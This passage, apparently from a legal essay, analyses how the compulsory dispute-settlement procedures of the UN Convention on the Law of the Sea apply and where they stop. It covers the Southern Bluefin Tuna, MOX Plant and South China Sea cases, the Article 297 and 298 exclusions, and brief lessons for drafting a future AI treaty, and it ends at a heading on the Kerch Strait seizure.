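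Japan argued that the dispute fell under the 1993 treaty. According to a summary on the environmental law portal InforMEA, ITLOS found that this treaty did not exclude the claimants' right to rely on the Convention. But ITLOS had to decide only whether the arbitrators appeared to have jurisdiction (*prima facie*), and the arbitrators would make the final decision on that question.

In 2000 the tribunal declined to hear the case. The 1993 treaty offers negotiation, mediation and similar methods, and allows a dispute to go to the ICJ or to arbitration only if all parties to the dispute consent in each case. The treaty does not mention Part XV, but the tribunal read the consent requirement as implicitly excluding compulsory procedures. It held, in a passage Kunoy quotes, that "the absence of an express exclusion of any procedure is not decisive". It added that the Convention "falls significantly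 short" of a truly comprehensive system of compulsory jurisdiction.

This reading could have made much of Part XV ineffective. Jurisdiction in international law ordinarily depends on consent, so treaties on fisheries and other ocean matters often have dispute clauses that require it. If every such clause excluded Part XV by implication, two states could lose compulsory jurisdiction over a subject just by signing a second treaty about it, without making a declaration and even if the subject was not on the closed list of exclusions that the Conference had fought over. One critique, *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (Röben, 2002), found the award "not convincing".

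There is an argument for the award, though. Three governments had agreed in writing that nobody would go to court without everyone's consent, and two of them then went to court under another treaty. Barbara Kwiatkowska defended the award in 2003. But Article 281 makes Part XV available unless the agreement excludes further procedures, and a clause that does not mention those procedures is weak evidence that the agreement excludes them. The majority's approach came close to making states opt in to Part XV, whereas Sir Kenneth Keith, the arbitrator who disagreed, argued that the article requires them to opt out.

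Later decisions have mostly followed Keith. In 2015 the South China Sea tribunal called the need for an express exclusion "the better view". China had relied on a 2002 declaration with south-east Asian states about conduct in those waters, but the tribunal found that it was a political document and not a binding agreement, so Article 281 did not apply. In 2016 a conciliation commission for Timor-Leste and Australia also found that Article 281 requires a legally binding agreement. The ICJ wrote in its 2017 judgment on Somalia and Kenya that a state may turn to Part XV after other methods fail, unless the agreement excludes the binding procedures. The court did not need this point for its decision, so it is weaker support than the 2015 award.

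Kunoy describes the newer reading as predominant and persuasive, but would also accept wording that shows an intention to exclude Part XV without expressly saying so. Several regional fisheries organisations have their own dispute procedures. Although none of their treaties expressly excludes Part XV, Kunoy thinks their members clearly meant those procedures to be exclusive. Accepting such wording would respect what those governments probably wanted, but it would also let defendants argue again about unstated intentions, which is how the applicants lost the tuna case.

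### The MOX Plant case and two competing courts

An older commitment to a different court complicated the MOX Plant case. Ireland and the United Kingdom were both members of the European Community, which had itself joined the Convention. The Community's treaty required its members to take disputes about Community law only to the Community's institutions. If the parts of the Convention that Ireland relied on were also Community law, the case belonged before the European Court of Justice.

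*Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* records the United Kingdom's early argument that parts of the case could have gone, or had already gone, to other bodies with binding powers. ITLOS still found in December 2001 that an Annex VII tribunal would have jurisdiction *prima facie*, and the arbitration continued.

Five days before the hearings opened in June 2003, the arbitrators learned that the European Commission was considering legal action. Ireland and the United Kingdom agreed that if the European Court had exclusive jurisdiction over disputes between member states under every part of the Convention, Article 282 would remove the tribunal's jurisdiction entirely. Neither government argued that the Court's jurisdiction went that far, but the tribunal could not rule out that the Court would find that it did. The tribunal held that European institutions, rather than the two governments, had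 to settle the question.

The tribunal suspended the case that month, citing "mutual respect and comity" between courts and the danger of conflicting decisions. In November it extended the suspension until the European Court had ruled, but kept parts of its earlier order in force, according to a further order published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Article 288(4) let the arbitrators decide whether they had jurisdiction, but the answer in this case depended on law that the European Court had final authority to interpret.

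In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland. According to Agence Europe's *Ireland has to settle differences over MOX nuclear plant with United Kingdom* (2006), the Court held that the provisions Ireland had invoked were part of the Community's legal order and that Ireland should have brought the dispute to the Court. The title of the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-459/03* (2006), states that Ireland had breached Community law by suing under the Convention. The Irish government would have found little warning in earlier cases because, according to *Freedom of member states to bring disputes before another court or tribunal* (2006), courts and scholars had barely noticed the relevant article in fifty years.

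The arbitrators closed the case in June 2008, more than six and a half years after Ireland filed it, without ruling on whether the discharges broke the Convention.

### Drafting a treaty that overlaps with others

A new treaty can address the problem in the Southern Bluefin Tuna case with one sentence, providing that another agreement displaces the treaty's courts only if it does so expressly. This rule should also cover existing agreements. The governments that signed them may never have considered how they would interact with a later treaty, so the lack of an express exclusion is poor evidence that those governments wanted to avoid the new courts.

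The MOX problem is harder because a new treaty cannot by itself release a state from its duties under an old one. ITLOS and the arbitrators both found jurisdiction *prima facie* over Ireland's claim, but Ireland still broke European law by bringing it. Negotiators would need to find out which future parties have already agreed to send disputes on certain subjects to another court, and specify which procedure applies to those disputes. They could also set a deadline for settling any conflict between the courts and allow interim orders in the meantime.

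An AI treaty would face the same problem with the European Union, which has its own AI legislation and court, so two member states might never be able to sue each other under the treaty. The rule that stopped Ireland would not apply to a dispute between a member state and an outside power such as China or the United States, but that dispute could still overlap with trade or security agreements that have their own procedures.

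## Which disputes may a state keep away from the tribunals?

The limits in Article 297 apply to every party automatically, but a state must make a written declaration to use the exclusions in Article 298. *Compulsory Jurisdiction Under UNCLOS* (Fıratlı, 2026) reports that 43 of the 170 parties have made one.

### Limits that apply to every party

Under Article 297(3), reproduced in the United Nations' *Settlement of Disputes*, a coastal state need not accept a binding ruling on several decisions about fishing in its EEZ. These include how much fish boats may take each year, how much its own fleet can catch, and whether other states may fish the surplus, which it should allow. The exemption also covers the conservation rules it sets.

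Suppose a coastal state sets the allowable catch at 100,000 tonnes and announces that its own boats can take all of it. A neighbour believes those boats can catch only 60,000 and wants access to the remaining 40,000. Even if the neighbour is right, no tribunal can order the coastal state to share.

The neighbour can still demand conciliation if it alleges that the coastal state has manifestly failed to protect its stocks from serious danger, arbitrarily refused to determine the allowable catch and its own fishing capacity, or arbitrarily refused to share a surplus it has declared. The coastal state in the example has determined its catch and capacity and declared no surplus, so the neighbour would struggle to fit its complaint under any of these grounds. The conciliation commission's report is not binding, and the commission may not substitute its own discretion for the coastal state's.

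The exemption covers only living resources in the EEZ, so disputes over fishing on the high seas can still go to a tribunal. It also protects only the coastal state, which "shall not be obliged to accept" binding settlement but appears to remain free to sue others over fishing in its zone.

The rule on research is similar. Foreign scientists need the coastal state's consent to work in its EEZ, and Article 297(2) exempts disputes over that consent, or over an order to stop a project, from binding rulings. Either side can ask for conciliation about a specific project, but the conciliation commission may not question the state's discretion to refuse consent on grounds the Convention allows, or to reserve particular areas for its own exploration.

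Article 297(1) confirms that certain disputes about a coastal state's powers do go to a tribunal. These cover navigation, overflight and cables, as well as claims that the coastal state has broken specified international rules on the marine environment. The coastal state can also sue a foreign state that abuses those freedoms in the zone.

Some disputes are on neither list. A dispute over a licence to drill for oil, for example, need not involve navigation, pollution or fish. On one reading, a tribunal may review a coastal state's use of its powers only in the cases that Article 297(1) names, which would rule out the oil dispute. On the other, Article 286 already sends every dispute to a tribunal unless a later article exempts it, and no article exempts disputes over oil. In 2015 the tribunal that heard Mauritius's case against the United Kingdom over a marine protected area around the Chagos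 Archipelago preferred the second reading. The text supports that reading better, because Article 297(1) contains no words of exclusion. But critics saw the award as part of a wider expansion of jurisdiction, and the article *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* accuses the tribunal of restricting the limits in both Article 297 and Article 298.

Article 294 also protects coastal states against weak claims. In a dispute of the kind that Article 297 covers, the defendant can ask the tribunal to decide early whether the claim abuses the legal process or has no apparent foundation. If the tribunal finds either, it must stop the case. This partly addresses the fear of constant harassment that Kenya's delegate voiced in 1976.

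### Exclusions that a state has to declare

Article 298 covers subjects on which governments thought a binding ruling would be too risky. Zou and Ye (2017) call it a "safety valve" in *Interpretation and Application of Article 298 of the Law of the Sea*. They write that an informal working group had agreed as early as 1974 that some matters were too sensitive for compulsory procedures.

A state may exclude disputes about the articles on drawing sea boundaries with its neighbours, and disputes involving historic bays or historic titles (long-standing claims to sovereignty over waters). Zou and Ye explain the boundary exclusion by the high stakes and by legal criteria that gave very little guidance, so governments could not predict how a judge would rule. A state that uses this exclusion may have to go through compulsory conciliation instead.

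A state may also exclude disputes concerning military activities, including those of government ships and aircraft "engaged in non-commercial service", so the vessel need not belong to a navy.

The exclusion for law enforcement covers only enforcement connected with the fisheries and research matters that Article 297 already exempts. A coastal state can keep a dispute out of court if its coastguard arrests a foreign trawler in the EEZ for breaking catch rules, but not if it arrests a ship for entering the safety zone around an oil platform.

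Read literally, the exclusion prevents tribunals from reviewing a coastal state's policing in the EEZ but not in the territorial sea, where the state has greater rights. Russia argued that this would be "paradoxical" in its case with Ukraine over waters around Crimea, according to the 2020 award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, though it conceded that the literal text covers only the EEZ. Ukraine replied that the provisions do not mention the territorial sea. The South China Sea tribunal had already read the text the same way as Ukraine in 2016, as Zou and Ye note. Russia had a point about the logic, but the drafters attached the exclusion to specific powers in the EEZ, and a tribunal cannot extend it just because the result is inconsistent.

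Finally, a state may exclude a dispute while the UN Security Council is dealing with it under the UN Charter. If the Council were dealing with a naval blockade, for example, a state that had made this declaration could not be sued over it. The exclusion lapses if the Council drops the matter from its agenda or tells the parties to use the Convention's procedures.

### The rules for a declaration

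**A state cannot add to the exceptions listed in Article 298.** Russia's declaration excludes disputes over law enforcement "in regard to the exercise of sovereign rights or jurisdiction", without the article's restriction to fisheries and research. In 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship under the Dutch flag, after a protest at an oil platform, and the Netherlands started an arbitration. Russia did not take part but invoked its declaration in a diplomatic note. According to Zou and Ye, the tribunal found the declaration broader than Article 298 permits and held that it could exclude only disputes over enforcement linked to fisheries or research. The case went ahead because the dispute was about the platform's safety zone.

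**A state may exclude some of the disputes on the list and not others.** ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298* shows that Singapore, for example, excludes only disputes over boundaries and historic claims, while Uruguay excludes only those over law enforcement.

A state can also reject one forum and keep the others. Denmark and Norway refuse only Annex VII arbitration for the subjects in Article 298. Both have accepted the ICJ, so a boundary dispute between them could still go to that court. But Ireland has chosen no forum, so a boundary dispute between Norway and Ireland would default to Annex VII arbitration. Norway has excluded that arbitration, so no tribunal could hear the case without a further agreement.

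**A state can opt out at any time, but not from a case that has begun.** Under Article 298(5), a new declaration does not affect proceedings already pending under Part XV. Kenya filed its declarations while Somalia's 2014 suit over their sea boundary was pending at the ICJ. It excluded boundary disputes in January 2017, then extended the exclusion to all the disputes listed in Article 298 in September 2021, less than three weeks before the Court gave judgment on the boundary. The Court's jurisdiction came from the optional clause, so a declaration under Article 298 could not have removed it even without this rule.

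The weak point of Article 298 is that it requires no notice, so a government that expects a lawsuit can opt out the day before its opponent files. By contrast, a state that revokes its choice of forum must wait three months for the revocation to take effect.

**A state cannot sue over a subject that it has excluded.** France has excluded boundary disputes, so the United Kingdom cannot bring a claim against it over their boundary. Under Article 298(3), France also cannot bring one without British consent, even though the United Kingdom has not excluded these disputes. Opting out is therefore a disadvantage too, especially for a state that might one day want to bring a claim.

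**A state can withdraw its declaration, wholly or in part.** Argentina, for example, had excluded disputes over military activities since ratifying the Convention. In October 2012, Ghana detained the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship. On 26 October, Argentina withdrew the exclusion for military activities by government ships and aircraft "with immediate effect", and within days it started an arbitration against Ghana. The timing suggests that Argentina wanted to prevent Ghana from using the exclusion against it. ITLOS ordered the ship's release that December.

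### What an opt-out leaves in place

A declaration under Article 298 lets a state keep certain disputes away from the tribunals, but it doesn't change the state's duties under the Convention. For example, Article 95 gives a warship on the high seas complete immunity from every state except its own, and a state that has excluded disputes over military activities must still respect that immunity. If it seizes a foreign warship in breach of Article 95, the other state can demand the ship back and ask for compensation, but no tribunal can rule on the demand if the dispute falls within the exclusion.

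A state that opts out also keeps its duty to seek a peaceful settlement, because Article 298 leaves the obligations in the first section of Part XV intact. Under Article 299, the two states can always agree to take an excluded dispute to court.

Unlike an opt-out, a reservation changes the duty itself. If the Convention allowed reservations to Article 95, a state could join without promising to respect the immunity of foreign warships, and seizing one would not breach the treaty. Article 309 bans such reservations. Some governments use the word loosely. Equatorial Guinea "enters a reservation" in its declaration on boundaries but refuses only the binding procedures, so its duties towards its neighbours stay the same.

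An opt-out also differs from a security clause that a state judges for itself. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for instance, lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Such wording leaves at least part of the decision to the government, but a World Trade Organization panel held in 2019 that it could still review whether the conditions for using the clause existed.

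Article 298 has no such wording and leaves the decision to the tribunal, so a defendant cannot end a case by saying that it is about military activities. Fıratlı writes that tribunals compare the claims with the scope of the exclusion rather than taking declarations "at face value".

| Device | Does the duty still bind? | Who decides whether the device applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit (Article 297) | Yes | The tribunal |
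| Opt-out (Article 298) | Yes | The tribunal |
| Reservation | No, as far as the reservation reaches | A tribunal, if one has jurisdiction |
| Self-judging security clause | Not while the state validly relies on the clause | Largely the state itself |

In an AI treaty, a government with secret military programmes would probably prefer a self-judging clause, because it would not have to trust judges to recognise a military dispute. Its treaty partners should prefer an opt-out. They would get no ruling on an excluded dispute, but the government would still be bound by the obligation and could not decide alone which disputes are excluded.

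### Exceptions or limits of consent?

Tribunals decide how far an exclusion reaches, and lawyers disagree about how they should interpret it. Some treat compulsory settlement as the rule and the exclusions as exceptions, which a tribunal should read narrowly. Others treat the exclusions as limits on what states consented to, and think a tribunal should read them like any other clause, without a preference for hearing the case.

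The structure of Part XV gives the narrow approach some support. Fıratlı describes compulsory settlement as the default and opt-outs as exceptions, and Article 298 is titled "Optional exceptions". In a second case against Russia, over naval vessels that Russia seized in 2018, Ukraine relied on Amerasinghe's remark that dispute settlement was the "pivot" of the whole compromise. According to the 2022 award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Ukraine also argued that the drafters had worded the exclusions deliberately and precisely.

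In the earlier case, Ukraine argued that on Russia's broad reading, once a state had unlawfully used force, all its later violations of the Convention "would be immunised". This overstates the effect of an opt-out, since the violations would remain unlawful. But Ukraine was right about the remedy, because a state could lose access to a tribunal over fishing or navigation merely because the dispute followed an invasion.

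The neutral approach starts from the rule that a tribunal can bind a state only with its consent. Article 286 makes compulsory settlement "subject to" the section that contains Articles 297 and 298, so a state that has declared an exclusion never agreed to binding rulings on that subject. Zou and Ye quote the lawyer Anne Sheehan, who called the dispute settlement provisions "a 'package deal' themselves", in which states accepted compulsory settlement in return for the exclusions. They warn that governments may come to distrust the system if tribunals do not give declarations full effect. Ye worked at a Chinese institute for South China Sea studies, and China had just lost a case in which it relied on its declaration, but neither fact affects whether the argument from consent is sound.

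In the naval vessels case, Russia argued that "military" means anything relating to the armed forces and that tribunals should not set a high threshold for what counts. It said a high threshold might encourage states to escalate a confrontation so that it qualified as military. This second argument is a guess about how governments behave, and Ukraine replied that it had no basis in the dispute.

Much of the legal argument has been about the word "concerning" in "disputes concerning military activities". In 2020 the tribunal in the first Ukrainian case contrasted the word with looser phrases elsewhere in the Convention, such as "arising out of". It concluded that the exclusion covers only disputes whose subject matter is military activities, and that a causal or historical link is not enough.

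Other courts have read similar words more broadly. Zou and Ye cite a 2013 judgment in which ITLOS held that a declaration about disputes "concerning" the arrest or detention of ships covered any article of the Convention with a bearing on arrest or detention, even one that mentioned neither. In 1978 the ICJ found that Greece's exclusion of disputes "relating to the territorial status of Greece" covered a dispute with Turkey over the continental shelf. Fıratlı checked dictionaries and found that "concerning" and "relating to" are nearly interchangeable.

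The word "concerning" cannot settle the matter alone, because Article 288 also uses it to give tribunals jurisdiction over disputes "concerning the interpretation or application" of the Convention. If the word is broad in the exclusion, it should presumably be broad in the grant of jurisdiction too. To avoid this, Russia argued that the two provisions have different functions, so an exclusion can reach beyond the immediate subject of a claim. Ukraine said the test was the same in both places and depended on the essence of the claim.

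The neutral approach seems sounder, since the exclusions were part of the bargain, but it helps defendants less than they might hope. The wording of the law enforcement exclusion is narrow, so a tribunal can read it narrowly without a presumption against exceptions. For military activities, asking what a claim is actually about respects the defendant's declaration without excluding every case in which a warship was nearby. That test still leaves tribunals a lot of discretion, and *The Scope of Compulsory Jurisdiction and Exceptions Thereto* finds their decisions under Part XV "in many regards difficult to reconcile". Negotiators of a new treaty could reduce the uncertainty by stating whether an exclusion covers only claims about the excluded activity itself or also claims about its consequences.

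## How much does an exclusion for boundaries and historic title remove?

On 25 August 2006, ten years after ratifying the Convention, China refused binding settlement for "all the categories of disputes" that Article 298 lets a state exclude. The Philippines still sued China over the South China Sea in January 2013, and won on nearly every point in July 2016.

Both governments claim Scarborough Shoal and some or all of the Spratly Islands, a group of small islands, rocks and reefs. China has also drawn a "nine-dash line" on its maps around most of the South China Sea, including waters close to the Philippines, where China has objected to Philippine oil exploration and restricted fishing.

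According to the *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2014), China rejected the Philippine notice and returned it within a month. Neither state had chosen a forum, so the dispute went to Annex VII arbitration, and the president of ITLOS appointed four of the five arbitrators. China took no part in the case, but the arbitrators treated its position paper as an objection to their jurisdiction. The Permanent Court of Arbitration records that they held a separate hearing on jurisdiction in July 2015. They issued an award on jurisdiction that October and a second award, mainly on the merits, on 12 July 2016.

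### How the Philippines framed its case

The Philippines could not ask for a ruling on who owned the islands, because the Convention has no rules on land ownership. It also could not ask for a boundary, because China had excluded boundary disputes. Its lawyers, who included Bernard Oxman, the former American negotiator, asked for neither in their 15 claims (called submissions).

| Claim | Exclusion at issue | Outcome |
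|---|---|---|
| China has no rights inside the nine-dash line beyond those in the Convention (1, 2) | Boundaries, historic title | Heard |
| Certain reefs and rocks generate small zones or none (3, 4, 6, 7) | Boundaries | Heard |
| Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal lie in the Philippine EEZ (5) | Boundaries | Heard |
| China interfered with Philippine oil and fisheries, and let its own boats fish there (8, 9) | Boundaries, fisheries, law enforcement | Heard |
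| China blocked traditional fishing at Scarborough Shoal and sailed dangerously near it (10, 13) | Law enforcement | Heard |
| China damaged the marine environment and built on Mischief Reef (11, 12) | Boundaries, military activities | Heard |
| China made the dispute worse during the case (14) | Military activities | Partly declined |
| China must respect Philippine rights in future (15) | None | No separate ruling needed |

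In 2015 the tribunal accepted jurisdiction over seven of these claims. It postponed deciding on seven more, because its jurisdiction over them depended on facts it had not yet examined. It asked the Philippines to narrow the last one.

### Zones and boundaries

An entitlement is the zone that a piece of land can generate under the Convention. A mainland coast or a full island generates an EEZ and a continental shelf. Under Article 121(3), "rocks which cannot sustain human habitation or economic life of their own" generate only a territorial sea. A reef that is dry only at low tide usually generates no zone.

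Delimitation is the later step of dividing the water where two entitlements overlap. Suppose one state owns a tiny piece of land 150 miles off another state's coast. If the land is a rock, its owner gets the water within 12 miles of it, and the water beyond that belongs to the other state's EEZ. If it is a full island, its 200-mile zone overlaps with the other state's, and the two states need a boundary. Deciding whether the land is a rock or a full island does not itself set that boundary.

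The tribunal used this distinction in 2015 and restated it in *The South China Sea Arbitration Award of 12 July 2016* (2016). It reasoned that although every boundary dispute involves entitlements, a dispute over entitlements need not involve a boundary, because the entitlements may not overlap. Article 298 supports this reading because the exclusion covers disputes about Articles 15, 74 and 83, which deal with delimitation, while the question of whether a feature is a rock arises under Article 121.

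ITLOS had called entitlement and delimitation distinct but interrelated in its 2012 judgment on the Bangladesh-Myanmar boundary, and both sides could have quoted that. The tribunal's distinction is difficult in practice because a ruling that a state's islands generate almost no maritime entitlement can leave that state with very little to negotiate about. A government that excluded boundary disputes may well have wanted to stop judges from deciding how much sea it gets, as well as from drawing the line.

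### Why Itu Aba mattered

For some claims, the distinction was not enough. China had built an artificial island on Mischief Reef, which is naturally dry only at low tide and lies about 125 miles from the Philippine island of Palawan. The tribunal could hold that this infringed Philippine rights only if the reef lay in the Philippine EEZ and in no zone of China's. If even one full island in the Spratlys lay close enough to the reef, China might have an overlapping zone, and which state had rights over the reef would depend on a boundary.

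So the tribunal had to examine the largest islands in the group, including ones the Philippines had not listed in its claims. The hardest case was Itu Aba, which China calls Taiping Dao. It is about 1.4 kilometres long and has wells and vegetation, and Taiwan keeps personnel there. The tribunal asked whether an island in its natural condition could support a stable community, or an economic life that did not depend on outside supplies or only on extracting resources. It did not count officials and soldiers whom a government supplies from elsewhere. By this test, Itu Aba and every other high-tide feature in the Spratlys were rocks. No Chinese zone could therefore overlap with the Philippine EEZ at Mischief Reef, so there was no boundary to draw.

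Because of the same finding, China could not rely on the automatic limit for fisheries or the exclusion for law enforcement in that zone. Both protect only the coastal state, which was the Philippines.

A court can properly decide a point of substance to find out whether it has jurisdiction. The tribunal also took a real risk, since it would have lost jurisdiction over several claims if it had decided differently on Itu Aba. But the reach of China's exclusion depended on one disputed reading of a vague clause that no court had interpreted in detail before. The Dutch law of the sea scholar Alex Oude Elferink, who has no stake in the dispute, called the tribunal's interpretation "a disquieting first" in the title of a 2016 comment.

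### Historic rights and historic title

The other half of the exclusion covers disputes "involving historic bays or titles", and the nine-dash line raised the question of whether it applied. The South China Sea is not a bay, so the answer depended on whether China claimed historic title. China had never explained exactly what it claimed. Its fullest statement referred to "relevant rights in the South China Sea, formed in the long historical course".

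The Philippines first argued that the exclusion covers historic title only when it arises in a boundary case. The South China Sea Arbitral Tribunal rejected this and adopted a broader reading, which favoured China. The English text is ambiguous, but the equally authoritative Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions clearly cover any dispute involving historic title.

The tribunal then concluded from the term's history that "historic title" means sovereignty over an area of sea. In 1951, in a case between the United Kingdom and Norway, the ICJ had described historic waters as waters that count as a state's internal waters only because of a historic title. The 1958 convention on the territorial sea used the term in the same sense, and the drafters of the 1982 Convention took over that provision with little discussion. "Historic rights" is a wider term that includes title and lesser claims,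 such as a right to fish in certain waters. The exclusion mentions only title, and the tribunal saw no sign that the drafters had meant to exempt a broad and undefined class of lesser claims.

China had not appeared to explain which kind of claim it was making, so the tribunal inferred this from China's conduct. In June 2012 a Chinese state oil company had offered exploration blocks along the western edge of the nine-dash line. Part of at least one block lay more than 200 miles from any land that China claimed, and beyond any continental shelf it could have there, so the Convention could not have given China rights to that area. A Chinese fishing ban of May 2012 and protests against Philippine oil contracts also suggested a claim to resources based on history.

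But China had repeatedly promised to respect freedom of navigation and overflight in the same waters. A state that had sovereignty over them would owe foreign ships only innocent passage and foreign aircraft no right of overflight. China had also drawn baselines for a territorial sea around Hainan and the Paracel Islands, which would have been pointless if the surrounding waters were already its own. The tribunal concluded that China claimed rights to the fish and oil but not sovereignty over the water, so the exclusion did not apply.

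One document suggested that China did claim historic title. In July 2011 its embassy in Manila wrote of "waters of which China has historic titles including sovereign rights and jurisdiction". The tribunal had only the English version and attributed the phrase to a translation error or loose drafting. That is plausible, because China usually spoke of historic rights, and the Chinese terms for the two ideas also differ. Still, it is uncomfortable for a tribunal to set aside an absent government's own words when they would have ended part of the case. The evidence about navigation is much stronger, because it does not depend on the choice of words.

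China could perhaps have avoided the tribunal's jurisdiction by claiming historic title outright. But that would have meant claiming nearly all of the South China Sea as sovereign waters, contradicting its assurances to every state whose ships use it. The tribunal left open whether the exclusion would cover a claim that large, which would have gone well beyond anything states had anticipated in 1982. In 2026, another tribunal made a finding on historic title over the Sea of Azov.

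Having found that it had jurisdiction, the tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights on the merits. It held that the Convention's rules on the EEZ leave no room for another state's historic rights to resources there, so any such rights had ended between the two countries once the Convention bound them both. It also doubted that China had ever had such rights. For most of history these waters were high seas, where anyone could fish, and using a freedom that everyone has does not create a special right, however long the use continues. China would have had to show that it had kept others away from the resources and that they had accepted this, and the tribunal found no evidence of Chinese control over fishing beyond the territorial sea. China also could not have a historic right to offshore oil, because extracting it from deep water had only recently become possible.

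### What the tribunal declined as military

The military exclusion did keep out some claims about events at Second Thomas Shoal. The Philippines deliberately grounded an old navy ship, the *Sierra Madre*, there in 1999 and has kept a small detachment of marines aboard ever since. During the arbitration, Chinese government vessels tried to stop the Philippines from resupplying and rotating the marines. The Philippines asked the tribunal to rule that these actions had aggravated the dispute, interfered with navigation and endangered the marines' health.

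The tribunal declined, describing the standoff as a "quintessentially military situation", with one side's armed forces facing a mixture of military and paramilitary forces. It did not require any shooting, and its conclusion did not change because many of the Chinese vessels belonged to civilian agencies.

The tribunal treated island-building differently, although the result looks at least as military to an outsider. From late 2013 China dredged huge amounts of sand and coral to build up seven reefs, some of which now have runways and harbours. Chinese officials, including the president, had said repeatedly that the construction was mainly for civilian purposes and that China did not intend to militarise the islands. The tribunal refused to classify the work as military when China itself had "consistently and officially resisted such classifications". It then found that China had seriously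 damaged the reefs, had built on Mischief Reef without Philippine permission and had aggravated the dispute by building while the case was under way.

To use the exclusion, China would have had to say that its public assurances were false. The tribunal's approach prevents a government from reassuring its neighbours in public and then pleading military necessity in court. Under an AI treaty, a government that had presented a computing centre as civilian might likewise be held to that description. Oddly, the approach also gives a state that openly announces a military build-up more protection from litigation than one that denies it. The tribunal did not have to decide for itself what the runways were for, which would have been hard without evidence from China. Later tribunals had to look more closely at what counts as military, notably in Ukraine's case over its naval vessels.

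### China's objection

China maintains that the case was one dispute about sovereignty and boundaries, which the Philippines split into separate questions that a tribunal would accept. In its position paper, China argued that nobody can say what waters a state may claim before deciding what land it owns, and that entitlements, the effect of islands and the final line all belong to a single process of delimitation. It also objected that the Philippines' selection of reefs left out Itu Aba and the islands that the Philippines itself occupied.

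Four Chinese institutions renewed the argument in July 2026 in a joint report, *Legal Critique of the South China Sea Arbitration Awards*. Xu Qi, one of its principal authors, told the state newspaper Global Times that the tribunal labelled the islands "rocks" to get round Article 298 (Fan and Feng 2026, *Chinese institutions release report rebuking SCS 'arbitration,' exposing tribunal as lacking jurisdiction*). On this reasoning, the label meant that China had no EEZ there, so there was no overlap and no boundary dispute for the article to exclude.

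The report also compares the case with the Chagos Archipelago arbitration, in which an Annex VII tribunal declined in 2015 to decide a claim that could not be separated from sovereignty. Xu says the South China Sea tribunal faced "essentially the same legal issue" and reached the opposite result.

The tribunal had answered much of this in its 2015 award. It accepted that the two countries disagreed about who owned the islands, but held that they could have other disputes as well. It said it would treat a Philippine submission as one about sovereignty if it had to decide ownership first, or if the Philippines' real aim was to strengthen its own claim to the land. It found that neither was the case. Whether a rock generates a maritime zone of 12 nautical miles or 200 does not depend on who owns it, so the tribunal could decide that question even if it assumed that China owned every island in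 the South China Sea.

This also weakens the comparison with Chagos. Mauritius asked the tribunal to find that the United Kingdom was not the "coastal State" there, which is hard to do without deciding who owns the islands. The Philippines did not name an owner in any of its claims.

Some of the report's other criticisms are weaker. It says the tribunal judged features more generously when the Philippines claimed them, but the tribunal also classified Thitu, the largest island the Philippines holds in the Spratlys, as a rock. It also found that two reefs stood above water at high tide, although the Philippines had argued that they did not. The report objects that the tribunal collected British, Japanese and French records on its own initiative and so became a "second complainant". But because China was absent, the arbitrators had to check the facts themselves, and the old surveys might have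 helped China.

The criticism of the test for rocks has more substance. According to Global Times, the tribunal added requirements such as "natural capacity" that are not in Article 121, and read "human habitation or economic life" as if it said "and". The tribunal in fact accepted that either would be enough, but it also thought that an island would ordinarily have an economic life of its own only if a stable community lived there. In practice, this comes close to requiring both.

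The report also maintains that the Spratlys are a single legal unit. If they were, China could claim zones from the group as a whole, and those zones would almost certainly overlap with the Philippine EEZ. But the Convention lets only archipelagic states, such as Indonesia, draw baselines around whole island groups, and China is not an archipelagic state.

Scholars outside the two countries have also disagreed. Stefan Talmon, a German professor of international law, argued in 2014, before the tribunal ruled, that it had no jurisdiction over the claims. Jerome Cohen, an American specialist in Chinese law, wrote in July 2016 that the outcome would bind China whether China liked it or not. Cohen's argument rests on the tribunal's power to rule on its own jurisdiction, so it would hold even if Talmon were right about the exclusions.

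I think the tribunal's reading of the text was stronger than China's, but China had a reasonable complaint about the result. The text excludes disputes about drawing boundaries and does not mention the zones that must exist before a boundary can be drawn. For Mischief Reef, however, the tribunal's ruling had much the same practical effect as a boundary ruling wholly in the Philippines' favour.

### What other governments could learn

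China's declaration used every exclusion on the list, but it removed only specific questions and not the whole dispute, as China had apparently expected. The Philippines could still bring a case by planning around the exclusions, but it got no ruling on who owns Scarborough Shoal or any of the Spratlys, no boundary and no protection for its marines on the *Sierra Madre*. It would also have lost its claims about Mischief Reef if Itu Aba had been a full island.

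China made the claimant's work easier. It left its historic claim vague, so the tribunal defined the claim for it. It also called its construction civilian, so the exclusion for military activities did not apply. By boycotting the case, it lost the chance to present its own evidence on Itu Aba. A defendant that took part and described its claims consistently might have kept more of the dispute out of court, although each such description has drawbacks outside the case.

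When drafters exclude a subject by name, they do not also exclude the questions that come before it. The states that negotiated the Convention could have exempted disputes about the status of islands by adding Article 121 to the list that names Articles 15, 74 and 83. Many governments would probably have refused, because such an exclusion would let a state claim 200 miles of sea around any rock without answering to a tribunal.

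The award binds China, but China still rejects it. Its foreign ministry called the ruling on jurisdiction "null and void" (*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2015), and People's Daily repeated the phrase for the final award on its tenth anniversary (*The so-called South China Sea arbitral award*, 2026). The Philippines, the United States and 12 other governments marked the anniversary with a statement reaffirming that states must resolve maritime disputes in accordance with the Convention (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026). Two weeks earlier, China's navy, air force and coastguard had patrolled around Scarborough Shoal (NUS Centre for International Law, *South China Sea News No. 153*, 2026). On 29 July the Philippines deposited a chart of its claimed waters around the shoal with the United Nations, though China still controlled the area (Inquirer, *PH deposits Panatag Shoal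 chart with UN, despite China control*). China's foreign ministry rejected the Philippine baselines two days later.

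## When does an action count as military?

On 25 November 2018 Russian forces seized two Ukrainian gunboats and a naval tug near the Kerch Strait, which joins the Black Sea to the Sea of Azov. Both countries had excluded disputes "concerning military activities" under Article 298, but the Convention does not define the phrase. In 2019 ITLOS provisionally treated the seizure as law enforcement. Three years later an Annex VII tribunal found that the day's events were military at first but no longer military by the time Russia held the crews. It postponed deciding exactly when they changed.

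### The seizure

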